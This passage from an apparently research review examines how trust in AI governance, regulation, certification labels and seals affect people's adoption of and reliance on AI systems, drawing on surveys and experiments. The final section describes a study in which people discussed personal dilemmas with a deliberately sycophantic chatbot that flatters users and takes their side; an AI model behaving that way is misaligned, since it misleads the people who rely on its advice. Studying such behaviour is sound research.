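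Careless answering could produce the same pattern. For each of the less familiar tools, 65% to 78% of participants had never used it, but someone who clicked at random would pick "never" only one time in five and would also do badly on the test. A modest number of such people would make low scorers appear to use these tools more than they do. They would matter much less for ChatGPT, which two thirds of participants had used. Careless answering can't easily explain the result for undergraduates, which held when Tully and colleagues left out the 42% who had failed an attention check.

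Newer data from Rutgers fit neither view. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%, about what guessing would achieve on a true-or-false test. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all adults. Heavy users' knowledge of AI seems to make them no better or worse at checking its output, but they are more confident, and overconfident people may check less.

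### What people report about checking

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. The figure does not show whether they did this for important work or only for minor tasks, or whether people with more confidence in AI governance skip more checks than others.

How often people notice errors is a rough indicator of whether they check, because people who never look seldom find any. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* asked how often people encountered "hallucinations", meaning wrong or made-up answers. Among those who used AI to find facts, 23% encountered them very or fairly often and 17% had never noticed one. Among those who did so daily, 33% encountered them that often and 11% had never noticed one.

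Some of that 11% have probably missed errors. Someone who gets 300 factual answers from a system that is wrong 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting no wrong answers. People who ask only easy questions would see fewer errors, but 75% of Britons who use AI ask it for information on complicated topics.

Fact-finders who often encountered errors trusted chatbots less as a source of information, with 21% giving them at least 6 out of 10, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never encountered them. Users may lose trust when they find mistakes, or trusting users may not look for them. However, daily fact-finders both noticed more errors than other users and trusted chatbots more, with 43% giving a score of at least 6. They have seen more answers, so noticing more errors doesn't show that they check a larger share.

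Tully and colleagues asked undergraduates more directly about checking. For each of four writing assignments, students chose from a scale that ran from not using a chatbot, through using it for ideas or a first draft, to letting it do the work and fixing any errors, and finally to handing in its text unchanged. Students who scored lower on the knowledge test gave answers closer to the unchecked end. Part of this difference reflects whether students used a chatbot at all, since the odds of using one fell by about 12% with each extra correct answer. It is therefore unclear whether low scorers who use chatbots check them less than high scorers who do. The researchers published their data, so anyone could test this by comparing only the students who would let the chatbot do the work.

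Distrust can filter out careful people only if distrustful people are more careful to begin with. The best evidence on this is indirect. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 Americans to read about advances in AI or in other sciences. People trusted the AI advances less. Conscientious people, who tend to be thorough and organised, were especially distrustful of AI in personal relationships, where the example was romantic chatbots. Personality made no difference in the language example, which was about the models behind ChatGPT. This gives little support to the idea that careful people are the ones who distrust the AI tools people use for work, though trusting a news item is very different from deciding to use a product.

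### Heavy users who want stricter rules

Many people who use AI often want more regulation of it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive American polling project Navigator Research, found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 62% among frequent users and 57% among people who said they loved the technology. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults.

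Someone who wants more regulation presumably thinks the present rules are inadequate, which is a large part of distrust in AI governance. If so, most of AI's frequent users have this distrust, and it can't be stopping many people from using AI. But support for regulation is an imperfect sign of distrust, since Bullock and colleagues found that people who trust the government are more likely to favour regulating AI.

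People who want stricter rules for AI aren't necessarily careful users, since they may want regulators to inspect it so that they don't have to. If so, heavy users who support regulation could be the first to check AI less carefully once it is regulated, provided they trust the regulator. When asked to name up to three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI, 48% of Americans in the October poll chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies themselves, while 17% trusted none of the options. An audit by outside experts might therefore reassure more people than a promise from a company.

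Distrust may also lead people to use AI less without giving it up. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in a British study deliberately limited how much AI they used, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. This fits the participation model, and it means that a selection effect could change how much people use AI even if it barely changes who uses it.

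### How large the selection effect could be

The American figures allow a rough estimate. If people who distrust AI's information catch 60% of its errors and people who trust it catch 30%, the average adult would catch 45%, since the adult population is split about evenly between the two groups. But 85% of trusting people use AI, compared with 40% of distrustful people, so the average user would catch about 40%. Distrustful people's lower use of AI would therefore reduce the average by only five points, even if they catch errors at twice the rate of trusting people.

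The effect is larger if we count answers instead of users, because trusting people use AI more often. If daily users ask 30 questions a month, weekly users four and occasional users one, trusting people ask about 78% of all questions, and users catch about 36% of errors. Confidence in AI governance is probably less closely linked to use than trust in AI's answers is. If 65% of people confident in governance used AI and 55% of the rest did, with the same rates of catching errors, the average user would catch about 44%, only a point below the average adult.

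These results depend on assuming that distrustful people catch twice as many errors as others. If they catch the same number, the average among the remaining users doesn't change, however many people distrust keeps away. If they catch fewer, perhaps because people who avoid AI get no practice at spotting its mistakes, distrust raises that average. None of the surveys rules out either possibility.

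A study that settled the question would recruit a random sample of about 4,000 adults, including people who never use AI, and first ask how confident they are in AI governance. Everyone would then do the same paid tasks, such as comparing insurance policies, and earn more for correct answers. The researchers would build an AI assistant with a few planted errors and record who opened its sources and who caught the errors. A random half of the participants would have to use the assistant, while the other half could choose whether to use it.

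Comparing the share of errors that users caught in the two halves would measure the selection effect. Results from the half who had to use the assistant would also show whether distrustful people are more careful. To test the effect of visible oversight, the researchers would tell a random half of each group that an independent body had audited the assistant. If people who had to use it then caught a smaller share of errors, hearing about the audit would have made them less vigilant. If the share fell only among people who had a choice, hearing about the audit would have drawn in less careful users.

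The study would need to be large because checking is hard to measure with a few tasks. With one planted error per person, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that catches 50% of errors and one that catches 60%. If about 60% of those with a choice picked the assistant, a study of 4,000 participants would have about 600 users in each of the smaller groups.

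An hour of paid tasks would still show little about everyday habits, so the researchers would also want records of participants' own chatbot use over several months. People who distrust AI companies and the government would probably be the least willing to share them, so the study would lose some of the people whose absence it was designed to measure.

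## Survey experiments: does regulation change willingness to adopt?

In a 2024 British survey, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. Agreeing with that statement is easy and doesn't show that anyone would use AI more. Instead of asking directly, survey experiments randomly vary what people read about the rules for an AI product. When the oversight looks stronger, consumers become more willing to use the product, typically by around 10 percentage points, but managers deciding whether their company should use AI become less willing.

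### An email app with servers in three places

The most direct test is *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products* (Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues, 2026). In April 2024, 1,734 people from the online panel Prolific, 890 in the United States and 844 in Europe, read about Smart-Scan, an invented app that reads users' email correspondence and helps them write better emails. Each person was randomly assigned one of 12 versions of the description, with about 145 people per version. In some versions the app was already switched on, and in others the user had to activate it. Some versions included more about the privacy risks, including the risk to the people users email. The app's servers were in the EU, the US or Hong Kong, and the law of that place would govern the data.

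Neither the default nor the extra detail about risks made a detectable difference, but where the app stored data did. Participants were 11.3 percentage points more willing to use the app if it stored their data in the EU than if it stored them in Hong Kong. The US was 7.3 points ahead of Hong Kong. Part of these gaps came from participants preferring storage in their own jurisdiction, which added 4 to 6 points. After accounting for that preference, the EU's lead over Hong Kong was about 8 points, and the US's was about 4, which could be chance.

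Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that strict privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), makes people less worried about sharing data. But people may also react to a place's reputation. Someone who reads "Hong Kong" may imagine the Chinese authorities reading her emails, whatever the privacy law there. Comparing the EU with the US reduces this problem, because American privacy law is weaker but few participants would have had the same fear about American servers. The EU's lead over the US was only 4 to 5 points, about the largest gap chance could easily produce.

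Two further results suggest that reputation explains much of participants' preferences. The home preference was statistically significant only among Americans, whose own law protects them less. When Brandimarte and colleagues varied how prominently they presented each jurisdiction's legal protection, the results did not change. If participants had been responding to the law itself, presenting it more prominently should have widened the gaps. A cleaner experiment would keep the servers in one country and tell half the participants that its parliament had tightened the law.

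Even the effect of location may not carry over to other kinds of AI. Confidence in governance should matter most for failures that users can't see, such as misuse of data on a distant server. It should matter less for a chatbot's answer about a train time, which a user can easily check.

### Trusting people and risk-takers

Brandimarte and colleagues also measured generalized trust and willingness to take risks, using questions from international surveys by Falk and colleagues that use scales from 0 to 10. If the Smart-Scan questions kept those scales, willingness to use the app was 1.2 percentage points higher for each extra point of trust and 2.7 percentage points higher for each extra point of risk tolerance. The most trusting people would then be 12 percentage points more willing to use the app than the least trusting, and the most risk-tolerant people 27 percentage points more willing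 than the least risk-tolerant.

In the Dutch study of shareholders, trusting households were 6.5 percentage points more likely to own shares, on a base of 13.5%. That study measured trust with a yes-or-no question, and people who answer it differently might be about four points apart on a scale from 0 to 10. A gap of that size implies a difference of about 5 percentage points in willingness to use Smart-Scan. Judging by the standard errors, either about a third or about two thirds of participants were willing to use it. Even on the lower figure, 5 percentage points is a difference of about 15%, compared with nearly 50% for Dutch shares. So trust in other people seems to matter proportionally much less for using the app than for owning shares.

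The estimate for the app could be too low because it holds constant people's concern about AI and their trust in what websites do with their data, and general distrust may work partly through those attitudes. Unlike the Dutch figure, it can't reflect people becoming more trusting through use, because the app doesn't exist.

The link with risk tolerance doesn't fit the investment model, in which risk aversion affects how many shares a person buys but not whether she buys any. This may be because an investor can start with one euro, whereas Smart-Scan needs access to the whole mailbox, so a cautious person can't limit the risk by using it a little.

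Attitudes also predicted willingness far better than the experimental conditions did. A model with the conditions, age, sex and country had a fit of 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding attitudes to privacy, risk, other people and AI raised the fit to 0.300. If these attitudes are hard to change, stricter law can increase adoption only among people who were already close to using the app.

### When the description names a regulator

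Participants in the Smart-Scan experiment had to infer the quality of the law from a place, but in medicine researchers can name the body that approved the system. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI model would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two visits that varied at random in six respects, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the AI.

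FDA approval made participants 11 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, and having a clinician in the room made them 18 points more likely. Performance mattered most. Participants were 33 points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. In the participation model, approval is only indirect evidence about the chance of a bad result, while performance is close to a direct measure of it. Participants always saw how well the AI performed, which patients seldom do, so approval could matter more in a real clinic.

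Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an AI smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. A statement that the device had regulatory approval made patients 19 percentage points more likely to say they would trust it more than the alternative, and 13 percentage points more likely to say they would use it.

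The effect on use was 20 points among patients who were good at reading health information and 6 points among the others. This matters for the selection effect because, if skilled readers also check an AI's output more carefully, approval would bring in mostly careful users. But skilled readers also responded more strongly to information about the device's accuracy, by 21 points compared with 8 for the others. The others may have read the labels less closely, in which case the gap is weak evidence about who would adopt the device.

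Both experiments mostly measure choices between AI products. Every visit in Bracic and colleagues' study involved AI, and Zhu and colleagues' pairs offered two versions of the same device. Approval can therefore change which system people choose without persuading anyone who avoids AI to use it. Zhu and colleagues came closer to measuring adoption in a second experiment, where patients rated one label at a time. Approval was again among the details that raised trust and the intention to use the device. But 72% of all ratings favoured using it, and 78% of the patients, who had volunteered for a health research registry, held a degree, so the sample probably included few people whom distrust keeps away from AI.

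Vague assurances seem to achieve less than a named regulator. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 experiment by Kleizen and colleagues, who gave citizens in Belgium general information about ethical AI in government projects. The information had little effect on their trust or support for the projects. Privacy concerns and existing trust in government or AI predicted their views better.

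### Managers plan to use less AI

The evidence on companies comes from an August 2019 survey of 1,245 US managers in healthcare, retail and transport, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) report it in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, and the same four researchers give a fuller account in a working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019).

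Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were profiting from it. A control group then read about bias, safety, privacy and transparency, with no mention of rules. The other managers read one of four descriptions of regulation:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies report on the effects of their AI systems
- the approach of the federal agency that oversees their industry
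- existing law on matters such as negligence and discrimination, which already applies to AI
- California's new privacy law

The researchers then asked in how many business processes, from 0 to 10, the managers would adopt AI in the following year. The average answer was 3.4. Managers who had read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act named 0.55 fewer processes (about 16%) than the control group. The descriptions of individual agencies had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

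Reminding managers of existing law reduced planned adoption at least as much as the bill did, even though the reminder gave them no new duties. Many managers had apparently not been thinking about their liability. The 16% may measure the effect of drawing attention to legal risk more than the effect of a new law. The real effect of regulation could be smaller, because attention fades, or larger, because compliance costs last.

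The fall was concentrated in companies with annual revenue below $10 million. The bill covered companies with receipts of at least $50 million or personal information on more than a million consumers, so most of these small companies would have been exempt. Their managers seem to have responded to the idea of regulation without knowing whether it applied to them. If so, a government could avoid some of the fall by making clear who is exempt.

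In retail, planned adoption was 23–28% lower under every description, but in transport no description had a significant effect. Only about 230 of the managers worked in transport, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect there.

All four descriptions also raised the importance managers gave to safety, and the descriptions of agencies raised concern about bias and transparency. Yet managers did not plan to cut their total AI budgets. Those who read about the bill moved about 3 percentage points of the budget into developing an AI strategy, mostly from staff training and software purchases. Less training could do harm that is easy to miss, because employees who understand a system less well are probably worse at catching its errors.

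In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, managers were deciding whether to begin using a technology that many of them could still ignore, so the 16% figure is a poor guide to what a new law would do now. The finding that rules can deter companies is more likely to still hold.

### Why buyers and deployers respond differently

The participation model accounts for both responses. In the earlier example, where a good result is worth 10, the cost of use k is 1 and the loss L from a bad result is 100, a consumer uses the system only if she believes it fails less than 8.2% of the time. If she believes it fails 10% of the time, she doesn't use it. If a new law persuades her that it fails 6% of the time, she starts using it. The law doesn't make the app more expensive or less useful to her, at least in an experiment where the price and features are the same under every law.

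Suppose a manager already believes that the failure rate is 6%, perhaps because her staff have tested the system. The law that made the consumer more confident tells her little about the system's quality. But if compliance raises k from 1 to 3, and fines and lawsuits raise L from 100 to 150, her threshold falls to 4.4% and she drops the system.

The law may be intended to make managers more reluctant to use AI. If it makes the consultant who bore only 5% of a loss of 1,000 bear half of it, the highest failure rate she will accept falls from 15% to 1.8%. She will use AI less, and her clients will be better off if the system fails, say, one time in ten. Cuéllar and colleagues similarly weigh slower adoption against better safety for consumers in their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*

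In a real market, companies' and consumers' responses to regulation would affect each other. Companies might adopt more AI if regulation reassured their customers, but the managers read nothing about customers. Consumers might lose interest if compliance raised a product's price or delayed its release, but Smart-Scan's users faced neither. Subtracting one experiment's result from the other's would therefore not give the net effect of regulation on AI use.

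### When the government uses AI

Experiments can also create doubt about oversight. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave 1,198 people in the UK three descriptions each, about tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some, officials did the work. In others, AI did routine parts of it with clear benefits. A third set described the same benefits but added a weakness in the government's control of the AI: the state was becoming unable to manage without it, citizens could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

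The AI with benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on the researchers' scale. It also increased people's feeling that they were losing control over important decisions by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Adding any of the weaknesses reduced trust below its level with human officials and raised the feeling of lost control to about 5.4, compared with 4.14 with officials. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a weakness wanted the state to use less AI.

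These effects are large compared with those of Smart-Scan's location. One reason is that Wuttke and colleagues explicitly described the danger and kept participants on the page for at least 30 seconds, whereas Brandimarte and colleagues left people to draw their own conclusions from a place name. None of the descriptions included a remedy, such as an appeals body that could overturn the AI's decisions. The experiment therefore shows that people lose confidence when they learn that control is weak, but not that stronger control would restore it.

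Like the OECD's survey, it measures approval of AI that people can't opt out of, not adoption. When the description had human officials, 45% of people wanted the state to use more AI. When it had the beneficial AI, only 23% did, even though trust had risen. Many people probably thought the state described already used as much AI as they wanted.

### From stated willingness to actual use

Participants in these experiments could not actually install Smart-Scan, visit the clinic or sign a contract for AI software. For one question, Brandimarte and colleagues paid £40 each to five people chosen at random from those who correctly guessed how many other participants would adopt the app. But this rewarded people for predicting survey answers rather than actual adoption.

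Stated concern about privacy is a poor guide to behaviour, a gap that researchers call the privacy paradox. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox*, by Herriger, Merlo and colleagues, reviews research on this gap for AI and related technologies. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants. Almost all were concerned about privacy, but whether they acted on that concern depended on what they knew, not on how concerned they were. So a person can object to a lax privacy regime in a survey and still use an assistant that falls under it, because she doesn't know which law applies or how to change her settings.

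Real choices can also be less sensitive to risk than hypothetical ones. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people decided whether to accept AI personalisation that might leak their data. Telling them that the chance of a leak was 30% did not lower adoption. A leak in an experiment is much less serious than a stranger reading years of email, so people might still respond to the same risk in Smart-Scan. But the result suggests that the 8 to 11 points from the hypothetical app are more likely to be too high than too low.

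A short description in a survey also makes the rules hard to miss, while in daily life most people never hear of them. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports a representative Forsa poll of 1,001 Germans. If a law raised willingness by 8 percentage points among the 28% who had heard of it and had no effect on the rest, average willingness would rise by about 2 points. Most surveys could not detect a change that small, and the effect on actual use would be smaller still, because some people who say they would use AI don't. The effect could be larger if companies advertised their compliance, since users would then see the assurance when choosing a product.

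The experiments also did not vary how well a regulator enforces its rules, although weak enforcement is a natural reason to distrust AI governance. They studied the decision to adopt AI but not how people use it afterward. For example, participants who liked Smart-Scan better with European servers never had to decide whether to read its emails before sending them. Irlenbusch (2026) concludes in *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, that distrust of institutions can make people underuse helpful AI, while people may also rely too much on systems that work badly.

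## Experiments with certificates and seals: trust, vigilance and reliance

A certificate is an organisation's statement that an AI system has met a set of criteria, and a seal or label is the logo that shows users that the system is certified. Seals are the most visible form of oversight, because users see them when they are deciding whether to use a system or follow its advice. Most experiments with seals, including the Smart-Scan experiment, measure only what people say. The few that ask people to hand over imaginary money or to work with the AI have found effects that are weaker or fade.

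### What people say about labelled AI

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing Swiss label, the Digital Trust Label, in a census-representative survey of 302 people. Participants imagined high-stakes AI systems that diagnosed illnesses, screened job applicants or approved loans, and low-stakes systems that chose music, planned routes or compared prices. The label increased trust and willingness to use the AI for both kinds of system, with a larger increase for the high-stakes systems.

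Auditors award this label on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability (such as keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users. Meeting these criteria is little evidence that an AI's diagnosis is correct. In interviews with 12 people, Scharowski and colleagues found that a label could ease worries about data but that worries about the AI's performance were harder to address. Yet the label raised trust most for diagnoses, hiring and loans, where a wrong decision does the most damage. Some participants may have taken the label as assurance that the AI's decisions were accurate, which the auditors hadn't examined.

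de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with a label they had designed. In the smallest, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company whose AI, MyJob, decided who got an interview. Those who saw the label scored 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale of intention to use such systems. In an experiment with 232 people, the same label raised the intention to use MyJob by 2.2 points, and a version that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

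There is no obvious reason for the same label to have twice the effect in one experiment as in the other. De Almeida and colleagues recruited both groups of participants through social media and private messages, so neither represents the public. The largest experiment is a better guide, with 846 participants recruited to match the British population by age, sex and ethnicity. They rated their intention to use the AI at 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it, a gap of 0.64 points or a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

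Even this gap may exaggerate what a label adds, because part of it could be a penalty for lacking one. The researchers told all 846 participants that some AI systems had earned a label, and told the group without one that their system had not. Similarly, people in the mask experiment were wary of those without masks but not bold with those who wore them.

Another result from this experiment suggests that the penalty is real. Every participant also rated a second AI system, which had no label. Those who had seen a label on the other system rated their intention to use this one at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among those who had seen no labels. The label raised intention to use the system that carried it by 0.64 points, but lowered intention to use the unlabelled one by 0.29. This loss offset nearly half of the gain, so a certificate could bring many more new users to the company that earns it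 than to the AI market as a whole.

In this experiment, unlike in the Swiss label survey, the label raised people's intention to use a low-stakes music recommender about as much as their intention to use the high-stakes MyJob. The participation model predicts that a label should make no difference for the music recommender, because a bad song wastes only a few seconds and listeners should try the recommender even if they think it often fails. Participants may have treated the label as a general sign of quality, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Either would raise ratings without changing what people use.

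### Who issues the seal

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, but did increase it among people who trusted the issuing institution. This second finding matters more for distrust in AI governance than any of the averages above, because it suggests that a seal may reassure only people who already trust the overseers.

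Scharowski and colleagues call certifiers "trust surrogates". A user who can't judge an AI system herself can rely on the certifier instead, but this only helps if she trusts the certifier. Suppose AI systems generally fail 10% of the time, while those that pass a genuine audit fail 3% of the time. A user who sees a seal and is 90% sure that the audit was genuine should expect a failure rate of 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 10%, or 3.7%. A user who is only 20% sure should expect 8.6%.

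In the earlier example, where an error costs 100 and a check costs 5, users check a system if they think it fails more than 5% of the time. Both users would check without the seal, but only the distrustful one would check with it. If checking is impossible, using the system is worthwhile only below a failure rate of 8.2%, so neither user would use it without the seal and only the trusting one would use it with the seal. A seal is therefore least likely to attract the people who avoid AI because they distrust it.

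The study by Wischnewski and colleagues doesn't prove this account, because participants already had opinions of the issuer, and those who trusted it may have been readier to trust any official-looking logo. Varying the issuer is a better test. In Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), *How to Certify AI*, 203 Germans judged certificates that differed in issuer and other features. The issuer mattered most for how trustworthy the AI seemed. How often the issuer checked the system, and by what criteria, mattered moderately, while a company's code of conduct or self-certification hardly mattered. For high-risk uses, people put more faith in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for the company's development process or management system. So people distinguish between logos and discount those that take a company little effort to get.

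Blösser and Weihrauch's *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024) found that consumers, on average, approved most of certification by the government and preferred non-profit certifiers to commercial ones. But this average doesn't show how people who distrust the government respond. In the American poll by Navigator Research, more people trusted independent experts to regulate AI than trusted a new federal agency. If people discount seals from bodies they distrust, a government seal would have little effect on the two thirds of Americans who doubt that the government can regulate AI, and a seal from independent experts might influence more of them.

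People can also trust a label because they know the person behind it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course that labelled AI-written study material as verified by an expert. The students' accounts suggest that they trusted the person who had checked the material, whom they knew from tutorials, and not the AI model. Most AI users will never have met the auditor, and the paper cautions that a label naming a stranger might not work as well.

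### Labels with levels, and products without labels

Unlike a seal, which a product either has or lacks, a label with several levels can warn people about a product as well as recommend it. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested such a label for data security and privacy, modelled on the traffic-light colours of Europe's Nutri-Score food label. The 102 participants rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that showed a low, intermediate or high level of protection. The higher the level, the more they trusted the product, the less anxious they felt about it and the more they were willing to pay.

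Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, repeated the test with 100 people, using invented brands and a label for trustworthiness as a whole. Higher levels again raised trust and the price people would pay, and also raised the intention to use the product. Because the products did not exist, neither study could compare people's trust with a product's real quality. But if the levels on real labels were accurate, such labels would lower trust in poor products as well as raise it in good ones, which an ordinary seal can't do.

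In both studies, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products with an intermediate label. So if labels are voluntary, the maker of a poor product does better without one. In the British experiment, people who had just seen a labelled system marked another system down when told outright that it had no label. This suggests that requiring sellers to either show their level or state that they have none would remove the advantage of saying nothing.

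The privacy study also compared the traffic-light label with one that gave the same information in words. The worded label produced more trust and less anxiety, but people were willing to pay more for products with the traffic-light label.

### Trust and money

A robo-adviser is software that invests its customers' money. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000, any part of which they could give to an online bank's robo-adviser. The rest would sit in an account and lose value to inflation. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers.

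One group got FinBot, an AI adviser, with no information about its quality. Another read that TÜV, a German certification body well known for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot. A third read that FinBot was formally verified, which means that mathematicians or computers have proved that a system has a certain property for every possible input, such as never recommending a high-risk portfolio to a cautious customer. Testing can't guarantee this because it covers only the cases tried. The last group got a human adviser, Holger Müller, who had his own certificate.

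| | FinBot, no information | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average amount invested | €51,700 | €54,500 | €56,000 | €59,700 |
| Median amount invested | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof, which led Tausch and colleagues to suggest that verification might influence behaviour without people noticing. But the differences in investment between the three versions of FinBot could easily be due to chance. Many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could change the median a lot. Average investment differed by only about €4,300 between the unassured and verified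 versions, while the standard deviation was about €31,000. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 800 people per group, and the study had about 130, so a small effect on investment is still possible.

The wording may explain why the certificate did not increase trust. Participants read that TÜV's certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and that the proof did not ensure that FinBot's work met the right standards or followed appropriate processes. De Almeida and colleagues, whose labels had large effects, told their British participants that experts had verified the system against the European Commission's criteria, and gave no such warning. Stating a certificate's limits may prevent overtrust by removing most of the reassurance, but nobody has tested this by showing the same certificate with and without the warning. Tausch and colleagues also point to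 research on website seals, which found that seals help only where trust is low. A bank's customers may already trust it enough.

Verification made people feel they understood FinBot better. The feeling was partly justified, since they had learned that someone had proved something about it. But the study did not test whether they understood it correctly, and someone who wrongly thinks she knows how a system works sees less reason to check it.

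Half the participants then read that the investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, a far larger difference than any between versions of FinBot. People rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. The researchers had told them that market conditions were partly responsible, and a single five-year result is weak evidence of an adviser's skill. The outcomes users see can therefore outweigh a seal, even when luck explains much of them.

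### Working with a certified system that fails

The robo-adviser study had no right or wrong answers, so it couldn't measure appropriate reliance. The closest test of how a certificate affects vigilance and reliance is an online experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. The experiment varied whether participants learned that the AI was certified and whether the AI was reliable. The figures here come from a summary of the research paper *Certified But Imperfect* by OwnYourAI, a consulting company.

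Before using the AI, people trusted it more if it was certified (average rating 3.53 against 3.19) and reported being less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). The summary doesn't include a measure of how much individual ratings varied. If they varied as much as in the robo-adviser study, the certificate raised trust by about 0.4 standard deviations and lowered vigilance by about 0.2, both modest effects.

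Because the unreliable AI could be certified too, the certificate in this experiment gave no information about quality. The extra trust and reduced vigilance were therefore unwarranted, and they are the clearest sign of overtrust in any of these studies. But people gave these ratings before they had any output to check, so the ratings show how careful they felt rather than how carefully they then worked.

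After people had used the AI, its reliability had the strongest influence on their trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer affected either directly. The certificate still affected trust indirectly, because a certified AI that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

The robo-adviser study found no clear sign of this backlash. After a loss, people's mistrust of the adviser and their ratings of its dependability changed by about the same amount whether or not it had a certificate or a proof. Trust did seem to change by different amounts, but the human adviser appeared to lose the most. The two studies are compatible if disappointment depends on expectations. TÜV's certificate hadn't raised trust in FinBot, so people had no raised expectations to be disappointed. They could also blame the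 market for a bad investment, whereas there is no similar outside cause to blame when an AI mislabels bacteria. A certifier whose seal does increase trust therefore takes on a risk, because a certified system could lose more trust after each failure than it would without the seal.

Certification seemed to improve how people relied on the AI. People with a certified AI had higher relative AI reliance, meaning that they more often accepted the AI's corrections of their own mistakes. The improvement was greatest with the unreliable version. A possible explanation is that people who see an AI make many errors start to ignore its good advice too, and a certificate makes them slower to do so.

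OwnYourAI describes this as more appropriate reliance, but appropriate reliance also includes relative self-reliance, which would fall if the certificate had also made people accept more of the AI's errors. The summary gives no figure for relative self-reliance.

When an AI is unreliable, a small loss of self-reliance can outweigh a large gain in accepted corrections. Suppose someone makes 20 decisions and would get 12 right alone, while the AI gets only 8 right. Both are right in 5 cases and both are wrong in 5, which leaves 3 cases in which the AI could correct her and 7 in which it could mislead her. Without a certificate, she accepts 1 of the 3 corrections and resists 6 of the 7 errors, so she gets 12 right. With a certificate, she accepts 2 corrections and resists 5 errors, and again gets 12 right. Her relative AI reliance doubles from 33% to 67% and her relative self-reliance falls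 only from 86% to 71%, but her accuracy does not change.

The results suggest some overtrust before people use a certified AI system and possibly better reliance while they use it. Which matters more depends on the kind of decision. Someone who uses an AI tool every day soon gets past her first impression, at least if she can see its mistakes. But someone who gives an app access to her medical records, or entrusts her inheritance to a robo-adviser, may make that decision only once. She has only her first impression to go on, and that is when the certificate matters most.

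### Trust can change without behaviour changing

An experiment with warning labels, the opposite of certificates, suggests that a certificate that raises trust may still have little effect on what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma in their personal relationships with a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to flatter users and take their side. One group saw no label, while the others saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about the effects of such a chatbot.

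The simple notice made no detectable difference to people's opinion of the chatbot. The two warnings lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would return. But people who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as the others, and the chatbot influenced them about as much.

The robo-adviser study helps explain why a small change in trust has so little effect. People who trusted their adviser more invested more, with a correlation of 0.46. Even if trust caused all of that correlation, a change of 0.18 standard deviations in trust would change the average investment by only about €2,600 out of €100,000. Some of the correlation must have other causes, such as experience with investing, so the true effect is probably smaller.

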